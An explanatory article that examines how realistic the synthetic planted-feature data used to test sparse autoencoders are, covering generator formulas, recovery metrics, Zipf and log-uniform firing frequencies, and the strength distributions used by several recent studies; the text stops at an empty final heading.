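# How realistic are the synthetic features used to test dictionary learning?

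## What a planted-feature test is and what it assumes

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for writing each item in a large dataset as a sum of a few parts from a shared list. Researchers who study the insides of language models use it to break down the numbers a model computes as it processes text, hoping that each part will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a place name or a line of computer code. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on those numbers. Nobody has the true list of parts for a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's list against it. In a planted-feature test, the experimenter makes artificial data from known parts, trains an SAE on the data, and compares the parts it finds with the known ones.

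The comparison is more useful the more closely the artificial data resemble real data. A method could succeed only because the artificial data are easier to decompose than real data, or fail only because they are difficult in a way that real data are not.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, two small models common in SAE research, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

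The linear representation hypothesis is that a model's activation vector is a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) split this into two claims, that activations decompose into parts that can be understood separately and that each part corresponds to a direction. How strongly a concept is present may depend on the text in a very complicated way, because the hypothesis only requires the step from these strengths to the vector to be linear. We use "feature" to mean a planted direction together with its coefficient on each sample, or the hypothesised counterpart in a real model.

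A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. The interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

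Superposition also makes features hard to read out. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out that a concept can be linearly encoded without being linearly recoverable. If k of N concepts are active at a time, the number of dimensions needed to recover them grows like k·ln(N/k) for nonlinear methods that exploit sparsity, and roughly like k² for a linear readout. For a million concepts with 100 active, they estimate about 920 dimensions for the nonlinear methods and about 20,000 for the linear readout. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two.

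### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is one such nonlinear method. It works in two steps, encoding and decoding:

z = σ(E(x − q) + e)

x̂ = Wz + q

Here x is the activation, E and e are the encoder's weights and biases, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The result z holds the activations of the SAE's latents, its hidden units. Each column of W is the decoder direction of one latent, and q is a constant offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

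loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second penalises codes with too much activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Many SAEs add a third term to revive latents that have stopped firing. L0 is the average number of latents active on a sample, and the term is also used for the average number of active planted features. The loss does not include the true features, but researchers hope that minimising it will recover them.

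Six variants recur in planted-feature studies, and they differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: the encoder sets negative values to zero, and S(z) is the sum of the latents' activations.
- TopK: the encoder keeps the k largest values on each sample and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty term.
- BatchTopK: the same selection runs over a whole batch, so k is only an average and single samples may use more or fewer latents.
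- JumpReLU: each latent has a learned threshold and outputs zero below it.
- Matryoshka: the latents are in a fixed order, and the first few hundred, say, must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must each longer run of them.
- Matching Pursuit: there is no separate encoder; the procedure picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder.

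### The generator and its hidden choices

Nearly all planted-feature generators are special cases of one formula:

x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢdᵢ + m + ε

The sum runs over N planted features, and the experimenter has to choose N because nobody knows how many features a real model has. The switch bᵢ is 1 when feature i fires and 0 otherwise. Its average is the firing probability, so the experimenter must decide how frequencies vary across features. The experimenter must also decide which features tend to fire together and which fire only when another does. The strength cᵢ needs a distribution too. The direction dᵢ, a vector of length one, can be random or follow a pattern. The bias m is a constant vector, the simplest stand-in for whatever is present on every token. The noise ε covers everything that is not a feature, and most generators set it to zero. Adding the terms makes the linear representation hypothesis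 true by construction. The test also usually assumes that samples are independent, although real tokens come in sequences.

A small case shows what an SAE is up against. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). On one sample the first two fire, with strengths 3 and 4, and the third stays off. With no bias and no noise,

x = 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) = (3, 4).

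The SAE receives only (3, 4), which also equals 5·(0.6, 0.8), so the third feature alone, at strength 5, would have produced the same vector. A sparsity penalty favours this wrong explanation because it uses one active feature instead of two, and a total strength of 5 instead of 7. Even an SAE whose decoder held all three planted directions perfectly could attribute this sample to the wrong feature. Noise makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart. Adding ε = (0.1, −0.2) changes x to (3.1, 3.8). The third feature alone, at strength 4.9, now differs from x by a vector of length 0.2, about the length of the noise.

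In dictionary-learning theory, the spark condition rules out such accidents. It requires that two different sets of coefficients, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same vector (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). The example meets the condition for k = 1 and fails it for k = 2. Assuming random directions is favorable as well as convenient, because with hundreds of dimensions and few active features, such exact coincidences practically never happen.

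### Where the usual settings came from

The older default has features that fire independently and equally often, in random directions, without noise. Much of it comes from mathematics, where the aim was to prove theorems, not to model neural networks. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) studied how many samples are enough to identify a dictionary. In their Bernoulli-Gaussian model, every feature has the same probability of being active, and each active feature's coefficient is drawn from a standard Gaussian, so half of the nonzero coefficients are negative. They needed a separate on/off variable because a continuous distribution practically never yields an exact zero, and they chose the Gaussian "mainly for simplicity reasons". Their theorem covers only a basis, which has as many directions as dimensions. They left noise and superposition (which they call the overcomplete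 case) to later research.

Elhage and colleagues brought a similar recipe into the study of neural networks. Each of their features is zero with a fixed probability, usually the same for all, and otherwise takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their directions are not random, however: a small network learned them, and finding out how it arranged them was the point of the exercise. Random directions are a convention of dictionary-learning experiments, and Song and colleagues still follow it, with 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and three features picked at random for each sample. (Fixing the count at three means that firing is not quite independent, since each feature picked leaves less room for the others.)

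Even early planted-feature tests had some realistic properties, and simple generators are still in use. In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran one of the first such tests of an SAE, using features with unequal frequencies and correlated firing. *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a guide to the widely used software library SAELens, starts with 16 features that each fire on a quarter of samples, in 32 dimensions, where none need overlap. It then introduces unequal frequencies, correlations and hierarchies as options.

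### Measuring recovery

Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish two ways recovery can fail. The SAE may learn the wrong directions, or it may learn the right directions but assign them the wrong coefficients.

For directions, the commonest measure is the matched cosine. An algorithm pairs decoder directions with planted directions one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs:

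matched cosine = (1/n) Σ |cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)|, with n the smaller of the number of latents and the number of features.

A score of 1 means that every pair lines up perfectly, but the SAE may still have missed some features. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 planted features, for example, an SAE could score 1 and miss three quarters of the features.

The nearest cosine compares each planted direction with the most similar decoder direction, even if that decoder direction is already matched to another feature. The Conjecture researchers averaged this over all features and called the result mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. Surplus latents don't lower the score, and an untrained dictionary of 3,200 random decoder directions in 100 dimensions would still score about 0.35.

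The coefficient correlation measures how closely each latent's activation follows the planted coefficient of its matched feature across samples. A coarser check is to score each latent as a yes-or-no detector of its feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is active, recall is the share of the feature's active samples on which the latent fires, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

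Papers use the same names for different metrics, so an MCC of 0.8 in one paper may not be comparable to an MCC of 0.8 in another. "MCC", for mean correlation coefficient, means the matched cosine in Song and colleagues, in the SAELens guide and in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), where it is called GT-MCC, for ground truth. In *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), MCC means the coefficient correlation, and the matched cosine is called DCS. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses the name DCS, but for a comparison of two SAEs trained from different random starts.

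Most studies also report explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

This measure needs no planted features, so it can also be used on real models. It measures how well a dictionary reconstructs the data, not whether it recovers the true features. In the worked example, the wrong account of (3, 4) reconstructs the sample perfectly.

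### Three generators compared

Three generators from 2026 show how widely designs can differ within the formula. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard benchmark that combines many realistic properties. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted many features per dimension because SAEs on real models have many latents per dimension. Choi and colleagues varied the number of features and how unequal their frequencies were, and held the rest fixed.

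| Setting | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (SynthSAEBench-16k) | Korznikov and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 | 3,200 | 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 | 768 |
| Features per dimension | about 21 | 32 | 4 to 16 |
| L0 of the planted features | 34 | 20 | 60 |
| Firing probabilities | Zipf exponent 0.5, between 0.0005 and 0.4 | all 0.00625, or log-uniform from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2 | Zipf exponent 0, 0.5, 0.7 or 1 |
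| Strengths | Gaussian cut off at zero, means from 5 down to 4 | log-normal (0, 0.25) | log-normal (0, 0.25) |
| Firing together | weak random correlations | independent | independent |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees holding 10,880 features | none | none |
| Directions | random, then pushed slightly apart | random | random |
| Bias | constant vector of length 0.5 | none | none |
| Noise | none | none | none |

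A feature's firing probability is proportional to rank^(−s), where s is the Zipf exponent in the table. When s is zero, all features fire equally often.

Synthetic tests differ widely in how crowded their features are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in their benchmark a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The same calculation for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions gives about 0.36, because crowding depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. Under the k·ln(N/k) rule, with the constant of one implied by the figure of 920 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues' generator would need about 102 dimensions and has 100. SynthSAEBench-16k would need about 210 and Choi and colleagues' largest setting about 320, and both have 768. The theory gives only how the requirement grows, not the constant, so these figures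 cannot show that recovery is impossible in any of the three. They do suggest that Korznikov and colleagues' generator is much closer to the limit than the other two.

### Three meanings of "realistic"

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that an SAE that fails even when the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is sound only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other respects, such as crowding. It therefore depends on how realistic the data are, and "realistic" has at least three meanings in this literature.

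The first is that the data match measured statistics. The vectors in SynthSAEBench-16k have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, the same as at layer 10 of Pythia-160M. Researchers can measure the length of an activation directly, but they can't do the same for the firing probability of a true feature. They can only count how often the latents of a trained SAE fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the degree of superposition.

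On the second meaning, a generator is realistic if SAEs trained on its output behave as they do on real models, for instance if the same architectures score best on the same measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely heavily on this kind of agreement. The Conjecture researchers had planned to change their toy data until the results resembled those from a small language model. Such agreement is useful, but it does not show that a generator's components are right, because quite different generators can produce the same behaviour.

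In the third and most demanding sense, a synthetic vector is realistic if the model processes it as it would a real activation. An experimenter could test this by replacing a real activation with the vector and checking whether the remaining layers respond as they do to real activations. None of the three generators in the table is built for such a test. Their directions are random and unrelated to any model's weights, so even a vector with the right length and sparsity would not correspond to anything Pythia-160M represents. To pass, a generator would have to take something from the model, either directions from a dictionary trained on its activations or real activations as the background.

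## How often each feature fires

The simplest generator gives every feature the same firing probability, which is L0/N for N features with an average of L0 active per sample. In the constant setting of Korznikov and colleagues, it is 0.625%. Equal probabilities are implausible if features stand for concepts in text, since far more sentences mention a person than mention a sextant. Most recent generators therefore make some features common and others rare, but their methods differ considerably.

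### Zipf and log-uniform frequencies

Under a Zipf law, the firing probability of the r-th most common feature is

p_r = C·r^(−s)

where s is the exponent, and the experimenter picks C so that the probabilities add up to the desired L0. With s = 1, the second most common feature fires half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth fires a hundredth as often.

In a log-uniform model, the experimenter sets a minimum and maximum firing probability, then draws the logarithm of each feature's probability uniformly between the logarithms of those limits. In the variable setting of Korznikov and colleagues, the probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. This range spans 4.3 powers of ten, so each tenfold band contains roughly 740 of the 3,200 features.

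Researchers describe both models as long-tailed, but the tails have different shapes. Under a Zipf law with exponent 1, 90% of features fire at most ten times as often as the rarest one. In the log-uniform setting, fewer than 25% do, and the others are spread evenly over the rest of the range on a log scale. The rarer half of the features produces about 7% of all firings under the Zipf law with 12,288 features, but only 0.7% in the log-uniform setting.

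### Why the floor matters as much as the exponent

Suppose an SAE trains on 200 million samples. The rarest feature in SynthSAEBench-16k fires with probability 0.0005, so the SAE meets it

200,000,000 × 0.0005 = 100,000 times.

The lowest probability in the log-uniform setting is 10^−5.5, which gives

200,000,000 × 0.00000316 ≈ 630 times.

An SAE could easily learn the first feature and miss the second, and the exponent alone would not show this. The largest and most unequal generator that Choi and colleagues used has an exponent of 1, twice that of SynthSAEBench-16k, yet its rarest feature fires about as often, on 0.049% of samples. The amount of data matters too. Choi and colleagues made five passes over the same million samples, so their rarest feature occurs in only about 490 distinct samples. When comparing two generators, counting how many times the rarest features occur in training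 is safer than comparing exponents.

Rare features would still be at a disadvantage with plentiful data. If an SAE leaves out a feature, its reconstruction gets worse only on the samples where that feature fires, so the loss increases roughly in proportion to the firing probability. In the log-uniform setting, missing the most common feature increases the loss about 20,000 times as much as missing the rarest. When only a limited number of latents can be active at once, the SAE will tend to learn the common features first.

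### The evidence from real models

Most of the evidence comes from counting how often SAE latents fire. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) ranked the latents of publicly released SAEs by frequency and fitted a Zipf curve. The curve explained 98.2% of the variation over the whole range, and 99.6% between ranks 100 and 20,000. These figures are weaker evidence for a Zipf distribution than they appear, because sorting makes any set of frequencies fall smoothly with rank, and many falling curves would fit fairly well.

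The fitted curve has an extra constant:

frequency ∝ 1/(rank + β)^α

For activations of the size found in GPT-2 Small, Ayonrinde estimated α at about 1.0 and β at about 6.8. A larger β makes the firing rates of the most frequent latents more similar. With α at 1, the second most frequent latent fires half as often as the first if β is 0, and 89% as often if β is 6.8. The same formula describes word frequencies in written English, with α at 1 and β at 2.7.

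Beyond about rank 20,000, latents fire less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde regards these as "dying" latents, which get few updates in training, become less useful as a result, and so fire even less. Real features may also become rare faster than a Zipf law allows, in which case a steeper tail, like that of the log-uniform model, would be more accurate. Frequency counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also provide little evidence about the lowest firing frequency, because researchers discard the rarest latents as dead, under one common rule after 10 million tokens without firing.

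A second piece of evidence comes from an experiment on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Ayonrinde built an SAE in which each latent has a quota and fires on the tokens that match it best until the quota runs out. One version gave every latent the same quota, and another used quotas that followed a Zipf curve. Ayonrinde then replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text survived. The Zipf version did better by more than 10% on this measure, called loss recovered.

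This is good evidence against equal frequencies but weaker evidence for a particular exponent, because the experiment compared only two shapes. Ayonrinde's training recipe may also have favoured the Zipf quotas, since the stage before the quotas used an extra loss that pushed rarely used latents towards a fitted Zipf curve. More broadly, SAE training may produce unequal frequencies by itself, because latents that happen to do well early receive more updates.

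Evidence that does not depend on SAEs also suggests that features fire at unequal rates. Choi and colleagues chose Zipf frequencies because concepts occur very unequally in the web data used to train large models. But a feature may not fire as often as its concept appears in text, since a model may have several features for one concept or none. There is therefore good evidence for unequal frequencies, and an exponent near 1 is a reasonable guess for the middle of the frequency ranking, but the tail remains uncertain.

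### Equal and unequal frequencies in a crowded space

Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE architectures on their constant and variable settings. Each SAE had one latent per planted feature and a target L0 of 20, which matched the true L0. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity to the nearest latent was above 0.8.

| Setting | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
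|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: features recovered | 99.9% | 3 of 3,200 | almost none |
| Variable: features recovered | 43% | 7–9% | 7–9% |

In the constant setting, the three architectures that failed still reached an explained variance of about 0.67. This is possible because the directions are crowded. The closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given vector, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. An SAE that can combine 20 such directions can reconstruct much of the vector without having found any planted feature.

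It is less clear why TopK succeeded. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of active latents leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. Features fire independently in this generator, so the number active on a sample varies around 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Unlike BatchTopK, TopK cannot follow that variation, so a better match to the data cannot explain its success.

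In the variable setting, all four architectures had an explained variance of about 0.71, and the features they recovered were almost all among the most common. In this generator, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK had recovered the most common 43%, it would have missed more than half of the features but only slightly more than 1% of all firings. That would be nearly enough for describing a typical activation, but it would fail someone searching for a rare concept.

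### Sixteen combinations of size and inequality

The two settings differ at once in their lowest frequency, their highest frequency and the shape of the distribution. Choi and colleagues varied frequencies more gradually, combining four Zipf exponents with four numbers of planted features. Each SAE had as many latents as planted features. For TopK and BatchTopK, they tried 60, 90 and 120 active latents and reported the best result. The table gives the matched cosine for three standard architectures and for ConSDL, the new method they proposed.

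| Method | Planted features | Exponent 0 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
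| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| BatchTopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| BatchTopK | 6,144 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK | 9,216 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| BatchTopK | 12,288 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| ConSDL | 3,072 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| ConSDL | 6,144 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ConSDL | 9,216 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ConSDL | 12,288 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

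A score of about 0.14 is what random directions would get here, so the lowest entries amount to complete failure.

Choi and colleagues conclude that recovery by existing methods declines as the dictionary grows and as frequencies become more unequal. In their table, recovery by TopK and BatchTopK always falls as the dictionary grows, but it does not always fall as frequencies become more unequal. With 9,216 features, TopK's matched cosine rises from 0.227 at exponent 0 to 0.512 at exponent 0.7, then falls to 0.445 at exponent 1. The coefficient correlation also rises, from 0.048 to 0.268, before falling to 0.230, so the rise is not an artifact of how the researchers compared directions. Part of the increase from exponent 0.5 to 0.7 may come from the number of active latents, since the best TopK result used 60 at exponents 0 and 0.5 and 90 at exponent 0.7.

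For TopK and BatchTopK, unequal firing frequencies lower recovery where it was high and raise it where it was low. The results of Korznikov and colleagues also fit this pattern. When frequencies changed from constant to variable, TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43%, while BatchTopK's rose from 0.1% to between 7% and 9%.

A plausible reason is that unequal frequencies make part of the problem easier. When 9,216 features are equally common, none stands out, and an SAE that cannot learn them all may learn none. At exponent 0.7, the most common quarter of the features accounts for about 64% of the firings, so training can make progress on roughly 2,300 features and treat the rest almost as noise. The average score then falls between success and failure. If the SAE could already learn every feature at equal frequencies, making the frequencies unequal would only take data away from the rare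 features.

Whether ReLU or TopK scores higher also depends on the exponent, so a benchmark that uses only one exponent could put either one ahead. With 9,216 equally common features, ReLU scores 0.78 and TopK scores 0.23. At exponent 1, ReLU scores 0.18 and TopK scores 0.45.

Constant frequencies also don't explain why BatchTopK failed for Korznikov and colleagues. BatchTopK scores 0.98 in the smallest setting of Choi and colleagues, where frequencies are just as constant. The two generators differ in other ways, including how crowded the directions are.

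### Features that accidentally became permanent

The results at exponent 1 have a complication. A Zipf law can assign a "probability" above 1, and Choi and colleagues' generator then cuts it down to 1. With 3,072 features and exponent 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/3,072 is about 8.61, so C is 60/8.61 = 6.97. The first six features get

6.97, 3.49, 2.32, 1.74, 1.39 and 1.16,

while the seventh gets 0.996. After the cut, the first six features are active on every sample. With 12,288 features, C falls to 6.004 and the sixth feature just passes the limit, at 1.0006, so there are six permanent features at every dictionary size.

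The cut also reduces the average number of active features, L0. In the smallest setting, the six features should have contributed 17.1 to L0 but can contribute only 6. The actual L0 is therefore about 49 with 3,072 features and 51 with 12,288, instead of the intended 60. A TopK SAE with 60 active latents has to use about ten more latents than the average sample has active features. At exponent 0.7, only one or two features are always active and L0 falls by less than one, and at exponent 0.5 the problem disappears.

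Raising the exponent from 0.7 to 1 makes the rare features rarer, makes several features fire on every sample, and lowers L0 by nine or more. The features that always fire are too few to move the average score directly, but they can disturb training because each adds a nearly constant vector to every sample. ReLU's explained variance at exponent 1 is negative at all four sizes, ranging from −0.07 to −0.38. An SAE that always returned the average activation would score zero, so neglecting rare features cannot by itself explain a negative score. Real models do have directions that are active on almost every token, but a generator should include them deliberately, so that the experimenter can vary them separately.

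Using the constant β from Ayonrinde's formula would remove most of this difficulty. With β at 6.8 and α at 1, the generator would cut one to three features, depending on the dictionary size, and L0 would fall by less than half a feature.

### Better inference on the same data

The data in the harder settings probably contain enough information to identify the features, despite the low scores there. Choi and colleagues trained Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL) on the same data, and its matched cosine stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 in all 16 settings.

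Instead of an encoder's single pass, ConSDL searches on each sample for the coefficients that suit the current dictionary. Training has four steps:

1. With the dictionary W fixed, find non-negative coefficients a that minimise ½‖x − Wa − q‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The last term is the same L1 penalty that ReLU SAEs use. The search uses a standard iterative algorithm called FISTA.
2. Keep the latents with nonzero coefficients and refit their strengths without the penalty, because the penalty makes every coefficient too small.
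3. Hold the coefficients fixed and adjust the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error.
4. During that adjustment, add a penalty when two latents active on the same sample point in very similar directions, so that they do not become duplicates.

The per-sample search is slow. On Pythia-160M activations with 12,288 latents, training takes about ten times as long per token as with TopK, and computing the latents afterwards takes about 22 times as long.

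Choi and colleagues also tested how much of the failure comes from the encoder alone. They froze the decoders of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with the per-sample search. For ReLU with 3,072 equally common features, where the directions were already nearly right, the coefficient correlation rose from 0.833 to 0.975. For TopK with 9,216 equally common features, it stayed at 0.048 because the search can't find the right coefficients when the dictionary is wrong. The search has to run during training, where it can also improve the dictionary.

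So the information needed to recover the features was present, but the ordinary SAEs failed to use it. This conclusion has limits. Choi and colleagues tuned the sparsity penalty separately for each setting to reach a comparable L0, and nobody knows the right L0 for a real model. At exponent 1, ConSDL also used between 103 and 128 latents per sample, more than twice the number of features present. Its success is not evidence about features as rare as the rarest in the log-uniform setting, which should occur about three times in a million samples.

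Real activations seem to be harder for ConSDL than any of the 16 synthetic settings. When Choi and colleagues trained it from different random starts, the matched cosine between the resulting dictionaries was at least 0.91 on synthetic data, but averaged 0.85 on activations from Pythia-160M and 0.88 on those from GPT-2 Small. Choi and colleagues suggest that real models may have more features or more unequal frequencies, or that their activations are not sparse sums of directions at all.

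### Which features a small dictionary can recover

In all these tests the SAE had a latent for every planted feature. Nobody can arrange this for a real model, which may have far more features than any SAE has latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a dictionary with too few latents can still recover true features, starting with the most common.

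They assume that exactly K features are active on each sample and that no feature is always accompanied by the same other feature. The active strengths must also vary freely, and the feature directions must be distinct enough for sparse coefficients to be recoverable. Now take a dictionary with m latents, K of them active at a time, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Let T(m) be the sum of the firing probabilities of all features beyond the m most common. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers feature i whenever

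p_i ≥ C·T(m),

where C is now a constant that depends on how accurate the recovery has to be. A feature is safe, in other words, if it fires often enough compared with everything that has to be left out.

For a Zipf law with exponent s above 1, T(m) shrinks in proportion to m^(1−s). The r-th feature's firing frequency is proportional to r^(−s), so the condition holds for r up to a constant times m^(1−1/s). With 4,096 latents, m^(1−1/s) is 64 for an exponent of 2 and 4 for an exponent of 1.2.

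At an exponent of 1, near Ayonrinde's estimate for real SAEs, the guarantee covers almost no features. If the dictionary has half as many latents as there are features, the omitted features together fire about 0.69 times as often as the most common one, so the theorem covers at most one feature for any C of 1 or more. None of the Zipf generators discussed so far has an exponent above 1.

Peng and colleagues note that their bound is probably far too conservative, and in their simulations SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. They planted 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active on each sample, and trained TopK SAEs of 128 to 4,096 latents on about a billion samples. They chose the active sets using Zipf weights with exponents between 0.8 and 2.4. Fixing the size of each set avoids probabilities above 1. They measured recovery as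 the largest n for which at least 90% of the n most common features had a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more.

The theorem assumes that training finds a dictionary with nearly optimal loss, but the failures of ordinary SAEs show that it doesn't always. When Choi and colleagues planted 9,216 equally common features, TopK had enough latents for all of them, so perfect reconstruction was possible in principle. But its explained variance was only about 0.4, and it recovered almost none of the features.

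If small dictionaries recover the most common features, those features should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two large text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of five larger SAEs. The latents that were active most often were the most likely to have these matches. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, and the shared ones tended to be common in both collections.

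The theory predicts these patterns, which would be surprising if SAE directions were arbitrary. They do not show whether the persistent directions are true features, because several SAEs could merge the same two features into one latent if the features usually fire together.

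## How strongly features fire

A feature's firing probability determines how many samples contain it. Each time the feature fires, the generator also draws a strength, the coefficient cᵢ in the formula, which determines how much the feature contributes to that sample. The spread of these strengths matters more than their overall scale, because multiplying them all by ten would only change the units. A feature may fire at nearly the same strength every time, or strongly on some samples and barely on others. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean measures this spread regardless of the units.

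### The distributions in use

Elhage and colleagues drew strengths uniformly between 0 and 1, as did Peng and colleagues. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses a standard Gaussian, the older mathematical convention. A Gaussian produces some negative strengths, which a ReLU latent cannot output, so a ReLU SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to represent one such feature.

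Other generators keep strengths positive. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each strength is the absolute value of a Gaussian draw plus 0.5, which rules out very weak firings. The generator in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds an adjustable minimum to an exponential draw. Korznikov et al. and Choi et al. use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the strength is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25.

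SynthSAEBench uses a rectified Gaussian (one cut off at zero), with means from 5 down to 4. The standard deviation differs from feature to feature but is typically around 0.5. (Many features also scale with the strength of a parent feature, which adds some spread.)

| Distribution of strengths | Used by | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Firings below half the mean strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gaussian, mean 4.5, standard deviation 0.5 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 0.11 | 3 in a million |
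| Log-normal, σ = 0.25 | Korznikov and colleagues; Choi and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| Half-normal plus 0.5 | *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | 0.46 | 12% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Elhage and colleagues; Peng and colleagues | 0.58 | 25% |
| Half-normal (a standard Gaussian without its sign) | O'Neill and colleagues | 0.76 | 31% |
| Exponential, with the minimum set to zero | limiting case of *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* | 1.00 | 39% |

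The ratio varies about ninefold, and the share of weak firings varies far more. In the two narrowest distributions, a typical feature is almost always either clearly on or completely off.

### What activation histograms show

Published values of this ratio for language-model latents are very hard to find. Researchers usually plot histograms for a few latents instead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) does this for four latents from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. That latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. In the model, weak activations may represent related ideas or low confidence, but they may also come from the SAE separating features badly or from interference between overlapping features.

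In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) measured how reliable weak activations are, using a latent for Arabic script in a one-layer model. When the latent's activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic. When it is barely active, only 25% are, so most of its weakest activations are probably false positives. But 25% is still nearly 200 times Arabic's 0.13% share of the training tokens, so some weak activations do reflect Arabic text.

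A histogram therefore mixes real firings with interference, and the ratio depends heavily on how much interference you remove. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent in GPT-2 Small that marks the first token of a text. Its most common activation is between 14.6 and 14.8, and these large values always occur on first tokens. More than half of its activations are much smaller and occur on later tokens, and the researchers suspect these are interference. The latent's activations have a very wide spread if the small ones are included, but seem to have very little on first tokens alone.

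The same researchers noticed that activation histograms often have several peaks, especially in early layers, though they call this evidence anecdotal. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen latents, includes 205 latents, five of which have two peaks. The latents were picked by hand, so this is not an estimate of how common two peaks are. None of the distributions in the table has more than one peak.

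Strengths also vary between features on the same sample. With log-normal strengths and 60 active features, the strongest is typically only about three times as strong as the weakest. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) found a much steeper fall from strong to weak in the language model Qwen3-4B, with a few extreme outliers. The image model CLIP had a flatter distribution. The paper's histograms pool all latents, so they don't show how much any one feature varies.

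Vompa argues that outliers favour Matching Pursuit, because it subtracts them before they can distort the recovery of weaker features. When SAE reconstructions replaced Qwen's activations, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.04 with Matching Pursuit and by 0.10 with TopK. If Vompa's explanation is right, a generator that gives features nearly equal strengths would not reproduce this advantage.

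### Why weak firings cause errors

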